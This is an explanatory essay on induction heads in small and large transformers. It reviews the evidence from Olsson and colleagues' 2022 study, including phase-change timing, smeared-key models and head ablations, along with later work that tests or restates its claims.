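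Without position information, a one-layer head can't distinguish two texts that contain the same earlier tokens in a different order. For example, induction should predict "urs" after "D urs X ley D" and "ley" after "D ley X urs D". But the head's attention scores depend only on pairs of tokens, and its output is a weighted average, which doesn't depend on order, so it must make the same prediction in both cases.

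Position information helps a little. A head could learn to look, say, four places back, but the distance to the last occurrence changes from one text to the next. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that no use of positions gets round the problem cheaply. For a text of n tokens, a one-layer transformer can always give the right answer only if

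h · m · p ≥ c · n

where h is the number of heads, m the dimension of the vectors, p the number of bits used for each number, and c a constant. The size of the model has to grow in proportion to the length of the text. With two layers, a fixed number of heads and dimensions is enough, and only the precision has to grow, in proportion to the logarithm of n.

The proof turns the model into a way of sending messages. Alice has a list of k bits, and Bob wants to know one of them, but Alice doesn't know which. If she can send only one message, it must contain at least k bits, since Bob might want any of them. They write a text together, with Alice's bits in every second place. Bob puts a question mark just before the bit he wants and zeros before the others, and the text ends with another question mark. A model that solves the induction task will answer with the token that followed the earlier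 question mark, which is Bob's bit.

In a one-layer model, each head's output at the end of the text is a weighted average over Alice's tokens and Bob's tokens. Alice can calculate her share on her own and send it to Bob in roughly m · p bits per head. Bob then adds his share and gets the answer. So h · m · p can't be much smaller than k, because a message that short couldn't give Bob whichever bit he wanted. This argument fails for two layers because the previous-token head mixes Bob's tokens into the vectors at Alice's positions, so Alice can't calculate her share without him.

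This result describes how the required model size grows with text length, and doesn't show that any particular one-layer model is too small. The models in the 2021 paper typically had 12 heads and 768 dimensions. At 16 bits per number, h · m · p is about 147,000, far more than their maximum text length of 2,048 tokens. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) likewise notes that bounds of this type allow fewer heads if the dimension or precision is higher, so they do not prove that a given number of heads must fail at every dimension and precision.

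The evidence that real one-layer models do not learn induction is therefore mostly experimental. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in their two-layer models but not their one-layer ones. Sanford and colleagues also cite 2023 work by Alberto Bietti and others, who had difficulty training one-layer transformers on a version of the task but succeeded with two layers. The theorem makes these results less surprising, because a one-layer solution would have to be large and probably contrived, while two layers can solve the task with one head each.

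### The name and the definition

Olsson and colleagues named induction heads by analogy with inductive reasoning, not proof by mathematical induction. In inductive reasoning, people expect a pattern to continue because it has held before. An induction head generalises from the current text, whereas a table of common word pairs would generalise from the training data. Since the rule is the same whatever the tokens are, it can work for names and phrases that did not appear in the training data.

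In its simplest form, induction is weak reasoning because it may rest on a single earlier case. On AXRP, Nanda gave the example of "James". If "Bond" followed it earlier, "Bond" might well follow it again, but so might a comma or "said". Induction works better on repeated passages. A model that recognises a repeated 30-token passage after five tokens can predict the other 25 with great confidence. Nanda thinks this is why models devote so many resources to induction, since most tokens in ordinary text are hard to predict with any certainty.

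The analogy doesn't define which heads count as induction heads, and neither did the first paper. Olsson and colleagues admitted that they had been "a bit vague" in 2021. They had found a group of behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together, and had called any head in that group an induction head. In 2022 they wanted to study models with MLP layers, whose weights they could not analyse in the same way, so they defined an induction head by what it does on repeated random tokens. It must attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current one (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying).

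The new definition can be used to count induction heads in a model of any size, but it no longer requires previous-token heads or K-composition. A head that does the same thing by a different mechanism also qualifies, and there are signs that GPT-2 uses one that passes positions between tokens. *Induction heads—illustrated*, an online guide, explains that this mechanism needs position information in the residual stream, so the models of 2021 could not have used it. Olsson and colleagues connected the two definitions by comparing them in small attention-only models, where they could apply both. Heads that scored highly for copying also tended to have positive eigenvalues in their OV circuits, and heads that scored highly for prefix matching tended to have positive eigenvalues in the term that compares the current token with preceding ones.

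## What was varied, and what regularities appeared?

Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour, so they could look for them in any transformer at any point in training. They took the same measurements on 34 models, which differed in depth, size, type of layer and training data, and looked for changes that happened together. They also altered the architecture of a few models (the "smeared-key" models) and ablated heads in the small models to test whether induction heads caused the other changes. But they discovered the phase change by watching ordinary models train.

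### The 34 models

| Series | Layers | MLP layers | Training data | Snapshots per model | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, attention-only | 1 to 6 | No | Web pages, books, some code | 200 | 6 |
| Small, with MLPs | 1 to 6 | Yes | The same | 200 | 6 |
| Small, books only | 1 to 6 | Half with, half without | Internet books | 200 | 12 |
| Smeared-key models and their controls | 1 and 2 | Not stated | As for the first two series | 200 | 4 |
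| Full-scale, 13 million to 13 billion parameters | 4, 6, 10, 16, 24, 40 | Yes | An improved version of the mixed data | 14 or 15 | 6 |

Olsson and colleagues give only the total, so the counts in the last column are a reconstruction that adds up to it.

The small models all have 768 dimensions and 12 attention heads per layer, so a six-layer model has 72 heads. The researchers trained each model for 10,000 steps on about 10 billion tokens and saved a snapshot every 50 steps, or roughly every 50 million tokens.

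The full-scale models, which Anthropic also used for other projects, grow in every respect at once, from 32 heads in total in the smallest to 1,600 in the largest. The six-layer one has as many dimensions and heads as the six-layer small model with MLPs, so the two series overlap there. The researchers saved the full-scale models each time the number of training steps doubled, from step 32 to step 131,072, and once or twice more at the end. Three of these snapshots fall at about 1.1, 2.1 and 4.3 billion tokens. (In the two largest models, each step covered more tokens after 2.1 billion, so the third came later.) The phase change falls somewhere between 1 and 5 billion tokens, where a small model has dozens of snapshots and a full-scale model has two or three. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that two changes are more likely to coincide by chance with only 15 points in time.

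The researchers trained each model once, so they could not tell how much the results would vary between runs with different random starting weights. All the models trained on a given dataset also received the same text in the same order. If the text around the two-billionth token had been unusual, every model in the series would have reached it at the same point in training, and the resemblance between their training curves would have been misleading. The books-only models are a check on this, because they trained on different text and went through the phase change in the same way. No model trained on any text twice, so the models could not have improved by memorising passages that later reappeared.

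### Scoring the heads

The researchers scored every head separately for the two parts of the definition, averaging each score over ten random examples.

For prefix matching, they drew 25 random tokens, leaving out the most and least common ones, and repeated the sequence four times after a start token. The score is the average share of its attention that a head gives to the position where an induction head should look, just after an earlier occurrence of the current token. A head that spread its attention evenly over the text would give any one position between 1% and 4% of it during the repeats, while some heads in the 13-billion-parameter model scored above 0.9. (The published definition of prefix matching has been confusing since a correction in September 2022. It now has the head attending to tokens "followed by" the current one, which would be two positions too early, but the next sentence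 makes the intended meaning clear.)

To test copying, the researchers gave the head 25 random tokens with no repeats and calculated how its output would change the logits if no later layer processed it. They subtracted the average change, ignored tokens whose logits fell, and calculated how much of the remaining increase went to the token the head was attending to. A score of 1 means that all of the increase went to that token, and a score of −1 means that all of it went to other tokens. The test can underrate a head if later layers need to process its output. The researchers also left out the start token by mistake, and they report that some heads that match prefixes in real text get unusually low scores without it.

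Heads' prefix matching and copying scores form a continuum, so they do not divide heads perfectly into induction heads and others. Still, a clear group of heads scores far above chance on both, and the separation is sharper in small models than in full-scale ones. Heads with a positive prefix matching score are also more likely to have a positive copying score, especially if they match prefixes very well. The two tests do not guarantee this, because prefix matching depends on the QK circuit and copying depends on the OV circuit.

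### Comparing predictions token by token

A model's average loss can fall steadily while the model changes which tokens it is good at predicting. To detect such changes, Olsson and colleagues picked one random token from each of 10,000 stretches of text and recorded every snapshot's loss on those tokens. Treated as coordinates, the losses make each snapshot a point in a 10,000-dimensional space and a model's training a path through that space.

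They then used principal component analysis to draw the paths in two dimensions. This method finds the direction in which the points are most spread out, then the perpendicular direction in which they are next most spread out, and plots each point by its position along the two. The researchers analyzed 200 snapshots from each of 12 small models together, 2,400 points in total, so all these paths appear on the same axes. They analyzed the full-scale models separately, using about 90 points.

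A turn in such a path shows that the model has begun to learn something different. Suppose a model's losses on two tokens are 8 and 8 in the first snapshot, then 5 and 5, then 4 and 4, then 4 and 2. The average falls smoothly, from 8 to 5 to 4 to 3. But the path runs along the diagonal while both losses fall equally, then turns at the third snapshot, after which only the second loss keeps falling. The turn doesn't show what the model has begun to learn, and a two-dimensional plot leaves out any movement in the other 9,998 dimensions.

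### What changed together

The main results can be put as five if-then statements:

1. If a model has more than one layer, its token-loss difference rises abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, and then stays near 0.4 until training ends.
2. If the token-loss difference is rising in this way, induction heads are forming. Heads with high prefix matching scores appear in the same window.
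3. If a model is in this window, its loss curve has a bump. The loss normally falls more and more slowly, but here it falls faster for a while before slowing down again.
4. If a model is in this window, its path through the space of token losses turns sharply.
5. If a model has only one layer, none of this happens. It forms no induction heads, its token-loss difference stays low, and its loss curve and path show no bump or turn.

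Before the window, the model gives a typical token at position 500 at most 1.16 times the probability it gives one at position 50. After the window, the ratio is about 1.5. Olsson and colleagues report that over 75% of the final difference in loss between the two positions develops in the window. A rise from 0.15 to 0.4 nats would account for only about 63%, so the higher figure implies that the difference typically started below 0.1 nats.

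The loss curve averages over so many tokens that a model could learn arithmetic without visibly affecting it, so a change that produces a visible bump must affect predictions widely. In small models, the bump is also where the loss curves of deeper models first separate from that of the one-layer model.

The researchers defined the phase-change window as the stretch in which the token-loss difference changed fastest, then checked whether the other three changes fell inside it. The four changes are therefore not quite independent ways of dating the phase change. Still, it is a real finding that the other three fell inside the window, and a precise one in the small models, which had dozens of snapshots there.

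An abrupt rise might also be an artefact of comparing positions 50 and 500, so the researchers plotted how quickly the loss falls with position, for all 512 positions and throughout training. Before the phase change, the loss largely stopped improving after about the 50th token. Afterwards it kept improving beyond that point. The abrupt change is therefore visible without choosing two positions. The plot also shows that position 50 is a convenient baseline, because most of what the model gains later comes after that position and so is included in the difference between the two losses.

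Earlier work gives some support to the exception for one-layer models. Kaplan and colleagues had found that one-layer transformers do not follow the same scaling laws (regular relationships between a model's size and its loss) as deeper ones. Olsson and colleagues think the lack of induction heads may be the reason. But the exception alone is weak evidence about induction heads, because one-layer models also lack every other mechanism that needs two layers.

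Induction heads form at about the same point in training across these models, but in different layers. In the small attention-only models they form in the last layer. In the five- and six-layer models with MLPs, more of them form in the second-to-last layer, and in the 24- and 40-layer models most of them are in the first half. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, applied the same definition to two public model families, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, and found likely induction heads mostly from the middle layers onwards. Depth therefore seems to be a poor guide to which heads are induction heads.

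### Better at "Dursleys", worse at "Mrs Potter"

To see what the models were learning during the phase change, Olsson and colleagues compared the losses on individual tokens just before and just after it. They used the opening of the first Harry Potter novel, a passage that repeats several names. Most of the large changes were on tokens that had already appeared in the passage.

One token that the model predicted much better was "leys", the last of the four tokens in "The Dursleys". The phrase occurs several times, and after the phase change the model used the earlier occurrences to complete it.

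Predictions for other tokens got worse, even though the model's average loss fell during the same period. The passage mentions "Mrs Dursley" twice before it first mentions "Mrs Potter". At the third "Mrs", a model that has been through the phase change predicts "D", the first token of "Dursley", and gives "Potter" a lower probability than it did before the change.

The "Mrs Potter" error is the more informative of the two examples. Many kinds of progress would help a model predict a name it has already seen, including a general tendency to repeat recent words. It's harder to see why a general improvement would make the model worse at one token. The rule "what followed this token before will follow it again" predicts both the error and where it will occur. The rule doesn't identify the component responsible, since any part of the model that tracked which tokens had followed which in the text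 could produce the same error.

Olsson and colleagues present the passage as an anecdote that gives an intuition. For a more systematic comparison, they measured how the loss on each of the 10,000 tokens from the principal component analysis changed between the start and the end of the phase change. They later judged the effect of ablating a head by comparing it with this pattern.

### When the phase change happens

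The researchers give two ranges for when the phase change occurs. The main text puts it at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which they estimate to be the first 1% or 2% of training for large models. Their description of the small models puts it at about 1 to 3 billion tokens. They do not explain the difference.

The date matters because a change in the training settings could have caused the abrupt shift. Two settings changed while the small models were training. The learning rate, which controls how far the training algorithm adjusts the weights at each step, rose from a low value over the first 1.5 billion tokens, a common procedure called warm-up. At step 4,750, after about 5 billion tokens, the researchers reduced weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step.

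In the main text, Olsson and colleagues report that the window of the phase change does not appear to match a scheduled change in either setting. Neither pair of dates for the window quite supports this. If it ran from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, warm-up had ended long before, but weight decay was cut right at the end of the window. If it ran from 1 to 3 billion, weight decay was cut much later, but warm-up was still going on during the first quarter of the window. They do acknowledge the overlap with warm-up in their description of the small models.

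The one-layer models are better evidence against this explanation. They had the same training schedule but no phase change, so the schedule alone can't produce one. It may still have influenced when the phase change began or how steep it was, and none of the 34 models was trained on a different schedule to test this.

### What the common window depends on

The researchers also kept other settings constant. All the models had the same vocabulary and a context window of 8,192 tokens, the longest text they could take in. For the first 2.1 billion tokens of training, they all processed about a million tokens per step. So when models of very different sizes changed at about the same time, the cause might have been a general property of transformers or these shared settings.

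Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, separated these possibilities by varying two of the settings. They trained models with contexts of 4 to 2,048 tokens and with batches of 4 to 512 texts per step, and noted when prefix matching scores began to rise. The settings made a large difference. Their best fit for the number of training tokens at which induction heads start to form is

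tokens ≈ 573,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

where B is the number of texts in a batch and C is the length of the context. Doubling the batch size delays induction heads by about 55%, counted in tokens, and doubling the context delays them by about 30%. Counted in training steps they appear sooner in both cases, because each step covers twice as much text. The formula fitted models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and adding the size of the model did not significantly improve the prediction.

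This confirms the 2022 finding that model size seems to have little effect on when induction heads form. But the window of a few billion tokens does not hold for all transformers. The 34 models probably shared it because they processed similar amounts of text at each training step. An earlier study by Aoyama and Wilcox had found induction heads forming anywhere between 64 million and 2 billion tokens.

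Aoyama and colleagues also repeated six of their settings from three random starting points each. The timing varied little between runs of the same setting. This makes it less likely that the single runs of 2022 were misleading about timing, although the repeated models had only 50 million parameters.

Context length also affects whether induction heads form. Aoyama and colleagues trained models on ordinary text, and those with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer never formed induction heads. But Lieberum reported that models easily learned induction on artificial data with a context of four tokens. He suggested that the minimum depends on how useful induction is for predicting the data. The two results fit this idea, because 16 tokens of ordinary text seldom contain a repeated pair of tokens, while an experimenter can put one into every four-token sequence. The rule that models with more than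 one layer form induction heads therefore needs the further condition that the training text contains enough repetition within the context length.

### The constant 0.4 nats

Olsson and colleagues list several findings they could not explain. The strangest is that the token-loss difference ends up at about 0.4 nats in almost every model with more than one layer, even though most abilities in machine learning improve with size and training. The value is nearly the same in a two-layer model as in a 13-billion-parameter one, and it changes little even when a model trains for much longer after the phase change.

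The result doesn't depend on the choice of positions. The researchers also compared the loss at token 8,192, the end of the context, with the loss at many earlier positions, and the full-scale models still differed only slightly. For some of these positions, the smaller models gained a little more from context than the larger ones.

Large models predict better than small ones at every position. But they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, and after that the loss falls by roughly the same amount in models of all sizes. Kaplan and colleagues similarly found in 2020 that larger models improve more quickly over the early tokens. One possible reason is that large models store more information about the world and so can identify a document's topic from less text.

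A 0.4-nat drop in loss may be a greater achievement for a large model than for a small one. Suppose a small model's loss falls from 3.5 nats at the 50th token to 3.1 at the 500th, and a large model's falls from 2.5 to 2.1. Both have made the right token about 1.5 times as likely. But the small model has removed 11% of its loss and the large one 16%, and the large model had already learned whatever was easiest to predict. When they look at it this way, Olsson and colleagues find the constant value "strange" rather than "shocking", but they still cannot say why the greater ability of large models so exactly offsets the greater difficulty of what they have left to learn.

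The constant also makes the measure less informative about what happens after the phase change. If a model improves equally at the 50th and 500th tokens, the difference in loss between them stays at 0.4 nats, even if the model now uses context in a completely different way. The researchers therefore consider their case stronger for the phase change than for fully trained models.

Later work shows that the value is not the same for every transformer that has been through a phase change. Besides their standard and looped models, Kapl and colleagues trained a "grown" model, which began with four layers and reached the standard model's 36 by repeatedly duplicating layers from its middle. All three were trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. Like the looped model, the grown model had a larger token-loss difference than the standard one. This was partly because it predicted early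 tokens less well. It did not catch up until about the 1,000th token, and was better after that. The near-constant value reported in 2022 may therefore hold only among models whose layers all train from the start, as in the series that Olsson and colleagues compared.

### Other anomalies

A second puzzle is that when the researchers ranked the full-scale models by how fast their loss was falling, the order reversed at about the time of the phase change. They describe the direction of the reversal inconsistently. They first say that the loss of the small models falls more slowly than that of the large ones before the phase change and faster after it, but shortly afterwards they call it unsurprising that small models learn faster early in training. Either way, the reversal is a further sign that something general changes in this period, and the formation of induction heads does not obviously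 explain it.

The remaining anomalies concern single models or heads:

- In the six-layer attention-only model, an unusual head develops in the second half of training. It isn't an induction head, yet ablating it changes the model's predictions in much the same way as undoing the phase change would.
- In the six-layer model with MLPs, ablating one particular induction head has the opposite effect on the token-loss difference from ablating the others. The same model has an unexplained spike in its loss.
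- In the four-layer model with MLPs, the effects of ablation do not stand out as sharply for particular heads as they do in every other model.
- In the 24- and 40-layer models, a few heads score well on prefix matching but have negative copying scores. They attend to the position that an induction head would choose, but do not promote the token they find there.

With one run per model, nobody could tell whether the first three were accidents of training or would recur. The heads in the last group are harder to dismiss as accidents because they appear in both of the largest models. The definition needs two tests because a researcher who measured only attention would have counted these heads as induction heads.

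## How strong was the causal evidence?

Induction heads and the difference in loss between early and late tokens develop during the same phase change in training, but this timing alone can't show that one causes the other. Olsson and colleagues therefore altered the architecture of some models to make induction heads easier to form, and checked whether the phase change then happened at a different time. They also ablated heads one at a time in training snapshots of small models, to see how much each snapshot relied on them.

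### Smeared keys

In an ordinary one-layer model, keys carry no information about the preceding token, which induction requires. A smeared-key model removes this obstacle by mixing each key with the one before it:

new kⱼ = σ(α) · kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) · kⱼ₋₁

Each head learns a number α during training, and the function σ(α) = 1/(1 + e^−α) turns it into a fraction between 0 and 1. If the fraction is close to 1, the head works like an ordinary one, and if it is close to 0, the head compares its query with the token before each position. The first token has no predecessor, so its key stays as it is.

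In the text "Mr Dursley and Mrs D", "Dursley" is split into "D", "urs" and "ley". Suppose the query for "D" scores 10 against the key of a "D" and 0 against every other key. With a fraction of 1, the head divides its attention between the two "D"s, which is useless for induction. With a fraction of 0.5, both "D"s and the "urs" after the first one score 5, and each gets about a third of the attention. With a fraction of 0.1, "urs" scores 9 and the "D"s only 1, so "urs" gets more than 99%. The head still has to learn to match and copy tokens, but it no longer needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer.

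If induction heads are the main mechanism of in-context learning, one-layer models with smeared keys should go through the phase change. Deeper models might go through it earlier than usual, since they don't need to form a previous-token head first. Olsson and colleagues also predicted that if induction heads were only one of several major contributors, part of the improvement in deeper models should come early and the rest at the usual time.

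The results agreed with the first set of predictions. The one-layer smeared-key model went through the phase change, while an ordinary one-layer model trained the same way did not. The two-layer smeared-key model went through it earlier than its ordinary counterpart. Olsson and colleagues also write that the improvement came earlier in "larger models", but they say they present only one- and two-layer versions. The published evidence therefore comes from two altered models and two controls, each trained once.

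Even so, this is much better evidence than the absence of a phase change in one-layer models. Smeared keys give a one-layer model just one of the abilities that normally need two layers, and its in-context learning improves. Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the "minimal mechanism" for greatly increased in-context learning, meaning that a transformer needs nothing more complicated. This leaves open whether large models improve in the same way, and whether they still rely on induction heads at the end of training.

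The alteration isn't perfectly specific to induction, though. A smeared key lets a head match any pair of neighbouring tokens, so it could, for example, distinguish "Obama" after "Michelle" from "Obama" after "Barack". That might improve some late predictions without any induction. Induction heads did form in the altered models, so this effect is unlikely to be the whole explanation, but the experiment can't rule out that it contributed.

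A later study is somewhat reassuring on this point. In *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) let each attention head mix in the previous position's key and value. A single layer of this kind learned to answer an artificial induction task perfectly, and much faster than an ordinary two-layer model. The change made no difference when the task was to memorise fixed three-token sequences, so the benefit was fairly specific to induction, at least on these two tasks. Xu and colleagues also trained language models with 2.9 billion and 19 billion parameters with this change, and reported better performance or faster learning. However, they judged those models by general benchmarks, so their work doesn't repeat the 2022 experiment on the token-loss difference at a larger scale.

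### Ablation with frozen attention patterns

Removing a head from a model has two effects. The information that the head moved is gone, and later heads may also attend to different positions, because their queries and keys partly depended on its output. Olsson and colleagues separated the two by running the model twice on the same text:

1. They ran the model normally, recorded the attention patterns of all heads and discarded the predictions.
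2. They ran it again with zeros in place of one head's output, and forced every head to use its recorded attention pattern.

In the second run, later heads attend to the same positions as in the first. The ablation therefore removes only what the head contributed to the content that later heads copy and to the final prediction. The researchers also ran full ablations, which let later heads' attention patterns change, but their main results use the frozen patterns.

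Whether attention patterns are frozen during ablation affects which heads get credit. A previous-token head contributes to induction by supplying the induction head's keys, which affect only the attention pattern. If the patterns are frozen, this contribution remains even when the previous-token head's output is removed. The whole circuit's benefit is then measured as the effect of ablating the induction head. A previous-token head may therefore have little effect in such a test even if the induction head depends on it completely.

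The researchers ablated the heads one at a time and measured each ablation on the same 10,000 stretches of text. They report more than 50,000 ablations in all. (The six models in one small series have 252 heads between them, so ablating each head in all 200 snapshots would take 50,400.)

They then measured the effect of each ablation in two ways. The first was the change in the token-loss difference. The second compared the ablation's effect with the phase change, using the loss on one token from each of the 10,000 stretches. For each model, they subtracted the losses at the start of the phase change from those at the end and scaled the resulting vector of 10,000 numbers to unit length, which gave what they call the "before-and-after" vector. For each ablation, they computed the changes in the same 10,000 losses and took the dot product of those changes with the before-and-after vector.

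An invented example with three tokens shows what this measures:

| Token | Loss before the phase change | Loss after it | Effect of ablating head A | Effect of ablating head B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "leys", in a repeated name | 4 | 2 | +1 | 0 |
| An ordinary word | 3 | 3 | 0 | +2 |
| "Potter", after two cases of "Mrs Dursley" | 2 | 3 | −0.5 | 0 |

The phase change altered the losses by (−2, 0, 1), or (−0.89, 0, 0.45) after scaling to length one. The dot product of this scaled vector with the loss changes from ablation is −1.12 for head A and 0 for head B. Ablating head B raises the average loss more, but it does so on a token that the phase change did not affect. Ablating head A makes "leys" harder to predict and "Potter" easier, which undoes half of what the phase change did.

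For induction heads, the dot product was negative. This is more informative than a rise in average loss would be, because it accounts for the tokens that the phase change made harder to predict. But the vector contains everything that changed between two snapshots, including progress unrelated to induction. A head can therefore have a negative dot product without being an induction head, like the unexplained head in the six-layer attention-only model.

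### "Almost all" of in-context learning

In the small attention-only models, Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads appeared to account for "almost all" in-context learning from the start of the phase change until the end of training. They didn't give a percentage. They also never removed all the induction heads together, so their conclusion depends on whether the effects of separate ablations can be added.

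Once the attention patterns in an attention-only model are frozen, each head only multiplies vectors by fixed matrices and adds the results. The logits are then a sum of terms, and ablating a head subtracts every term that passes through it. The sum is not quite exact, because the model rescales the residual stream to a standard size just before it computes the logits. The loss is also a nonlinear function of the logits.

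The last point matters when two heads do the same job. Suppose the right token would have a probability of 0.01 without either of two heads, and that each head adds 6 to its logit:

| Heads present | Probability of the right token | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| Either one | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Neither | 0.01 | 4.61 |

In this example, ablating either head alone raises the loss by only 0.22 nats, so both look fairly unimportant. Ablating both raises it by 4.61 nats, about ten times the sum of their separate effects. Single ablations therefore understate the heads' importance even though their contributions to the logits add exactly. Rescaling can make this worse because removing one head may amplify the other's output.

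Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that similar heads can mask each other in this way. If the induction heads duplicate one another, ablating them one at a time understates their combined effect. But if some other group of heads is redundant, each of its members will look unimportant, and the induction heads' contribution will be overstated. The obvious check is to ablate whole groups of heads. More generally, Barez and colleagues give redundant pathways as a reason why researchers often can't show that a circuit is strictly necessary or sufficient for a behaviour.

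Another oddity is that ablating most of the other heads increased the token-loss difference, even though damaging a model should hardly make it better at learning from context. The researchers' explanation is that a model can predict some tokens either from general knowledge of the language or from the preceding text. Suppose a model's loss is 3.0 nats at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th. Removing a head that helps with ordinary prediction might raise these losses to 3.3 and 2.7. The later loss rises less because the model can often use repetition in the text instead. The token-loss difference then grows from 0.4 to 0.6 nats, although the model has become worse at both positions.

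This also means that "almost all" is not a share in the usual sense, because if many heads have negative contributions, the positive ones can add up to more than the total. The ablations do show that induction heads are the ones in these models that substantially raise the token-loss difference.

An ablation removes everything a head does, so it can't show that the head matters because it performs induction. Researchers at Redwood Research, another group working on interpretability, ran a more specific test in two-layer attention-only models. Adam Scherlis described it in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. His group replaced a head's attention pattern with an idealised one and measured how much of the performance lost by ablating the head this recovered. For the previous-token head, attending to exactly the previous token recovered 99%. For the induction head, they had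 it attend to the first token and to any token that had followed an earlier copy of the current one. This recovered about 65%, and a version that also matched the last two tokens recovered another 10%.

About a quarter of the induction head's benefit therefore came from attention that neither rule describes. These figures are for the model's ordinary loss, not the token-loss difference, so they don't directly correct the claim about in-context learning. But they show that even in a very small model, evidence that the induction head causes an effect isn't enough to show that the induction rule causes it.

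For two-layer attention-only models, Olsson and colleagues also argue by elimination. The only other plausible source of in-context learning they see is simple copying heads, which make earlier tokens more likely without checking what came before them. But one-layer models also have copying heads and don't show the large improvement in in-context learning. Together with the ablations and the analysis of the weights, this argument makes a strong causal case for induction heads in these small models.

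### Why MLP layers weaken the inference

MLP layers don't respond in proportion to their input, so the effect of removing a head depends on which other heads are present. Olsson and colleagues give two examples. Removing a head may shift an MLP layer's input so far from its usual range that some neurons stop working properly, even if the head did nothing useful itself. Or an MLP layer may use information from two heads but work reasonably well with only one, so removing either head alone does little harm.

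The opposite error is also possible. If a neuron becomes active only when two heads both write to it, removing either head removes the neuron's whole benefit, so adding up the effects of the two ablations counts that benefit twice.

For small models with MLP layers, the researchers consider it settled that induction heads increase in-context learning as they measured it, but they regard the ablations as only "suggestive" evidence that induction heads are its main mechanism.

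The researchers ran no ablations on the full-scale models, the series that reaches 13 billion parameters, because doing so would have taken too much computation. A larger model has more heads to ablate, and each run takes longer. They estimated that the computation for a full set of ablations grows in proportion to N^1.33, where N is the number of parameters. A model a thousand times larger would therefore need about ten thousand times as much computation, and they wanted to repeat the ablations for every snapshot.

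### How the researchers graded their evidence

Olsson and colleagues separate two claims that are easy to confuse. One is that induction heads contribute some in-context learning, and the other is that they contribute the majority of it. They graded the evidence for both claims in each class of model:

| Claim | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
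| Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute the majority | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Each grade reflects the strongest of six arguments, which the researchers also graded one by one. For the claim about the majority in large models, they assessed them as follows:

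- The changes that happen together during training are medium correlational evidence.
- The smeared-key experiment is weak interventional evidence, although they present no large model with smeared keys.
- The ablations get no grade, because there were none.
- Some induction heads in the 13-billion-parameter model also translate or match abstract patterns, which makes the claim plausible.
- The known mechanism of induction heads gets no grade, because it doesn't show how much they contribute.
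- The similarity between small and large models is an argument by analogy.

The paper's best-known claim therefore rests mainly on the timing of changes during training. Olsson and colleagues grade the timing as medium evidence for all three classes of model. That is rather generous, since they warn elsewhere that the timing is weaker evidence in large models, where they had only about 15 snapshots.

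The more modest claim has better support. An induction head can find more earlier cases in a longer text, so it should help more with late tokens than with early ones. If a large model has heads that do this, they almost certainly contribute something to its token-loss difference, but we can't tell from this how much.

### From small models to large ones

Over 75% of the final token-loss difference develops during the phase change. Olsson and colleagues write that one might "naively" attribute that share to induction heads. They are right to be wary, because the figure only shows when the improvement occurred. Suppose the difference rises by 0.3 nats during the phase change, with induction heads contributing 0.2 and some other mechanism 0.1. The curves would look the same if induction heads had contributed all 0.3.

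The timing is uncertain in the full-scale models because their snapshots are far apart. If induction heads formed at 2.3 billion tokens and the token-loss difference rose at 4.0 billion, both changes would first appear in the snapshot at 4.3 billion. A small model would have had 34 snapshots between the two changes.

Better evidence about timing would not by itself rule out a common cause. The phase change might be the point at which a model learns to compose layers, so that heads in one layer begin to use the output of heads in an earlier layer. This would allow induction heads and many other kinds of head to form at the same time. If the other heads caused most of the improvement in in-context learning, induction heads would appear together with the improvement without being its main cause.

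The small models provide some evidence against the idea that other composed heads caused much of the improvement. A one-layer smeared-key model has no layers to compose, yet it went through the phase change, so composition can't be necessary for the improvement. In the two-layer smeared-key model, the induction heads formed earlier than usual, and Olsson and colleagues report that the improvement moved with them. Any part caused by other composed heads should have stayed at the usual time. Ablations of small attention-only models also indicate that most other heads contributed nothing to the improvement.

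The two-layer models have 24 heads, while the largest full-scale model has 1,600. Olsson and colleagues point out that a model with so many heads has room for kinds of composition that a small one doesn't. Above a certain size, heads that compose in these other ways might together contribute more to in-context learning than induction heads do. The researchers call this the most compelling alternative they can see. One way to test it would be to train a large model with smeared keys. If induction heads formed early but part of the improvement in in-context learning came later, something else would have to be responsible for that part.

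The researchers use an argument from continuity against the possibility that large models rely on a different mechanism for in-context learning. Small and large models go through the same phase change, form induction heads during it, gain about the same amount of in-context learning and follow similar paths in the space of token losses. The researchers ask at what size the mechanism would change, and why none of their measurements show the change.

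The force of this question depends on whether the measurements could detect such a change, and there is reason to doubt that they could. The token-loss difference is nearly the same in a two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter one, so it might easily miss a change of mechanism between them. The paths through the space of token losses aren't directly comparable either, because the small and full-scale models were plotted on different axes. And although every model has induction heads, they may not account for the same share of in-context learning in each.

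Olsson and colleagues advise caution about extrapolating over many orders of magnitude. They mention that Brown and colleagues had found abilities such as arithmetic changing abruptly with model size, even though the average loss improved smoothly. Testing the extrapolation required ablations in larger models. Other groups later ran these, including Yin and Steinhardt in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

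### How others restated the claim

Olsson and colleagues acknowledged these gaps. They called their case "circumstantial" and published partly to encourage others to report indirect evidence even when it isn't conclusive. But they state their claims more strongly in their headings than in their text. In the abstract, they suggest that induction heads "might constitute" the mechanism for most in-context learning, while a heading in the main part of the paper introduces arguments that induction heads "are the mechanism". Someone skimming the paper could easily come away with the stronger claim.

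Later papers restated the result, and some changed its scope. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), a survey of research on explaining language models, first describes induction heads cautiously, as "assumed critical" for in-context learning because the two appear together. It then cites Olsson and colleagues among studies that "demonstrated the causal relationships" by manipulating the heads. Olsson and colleagues did demonstrate this in models of up to six layers, but the survey states it without that restriction in a discussion of large language models.

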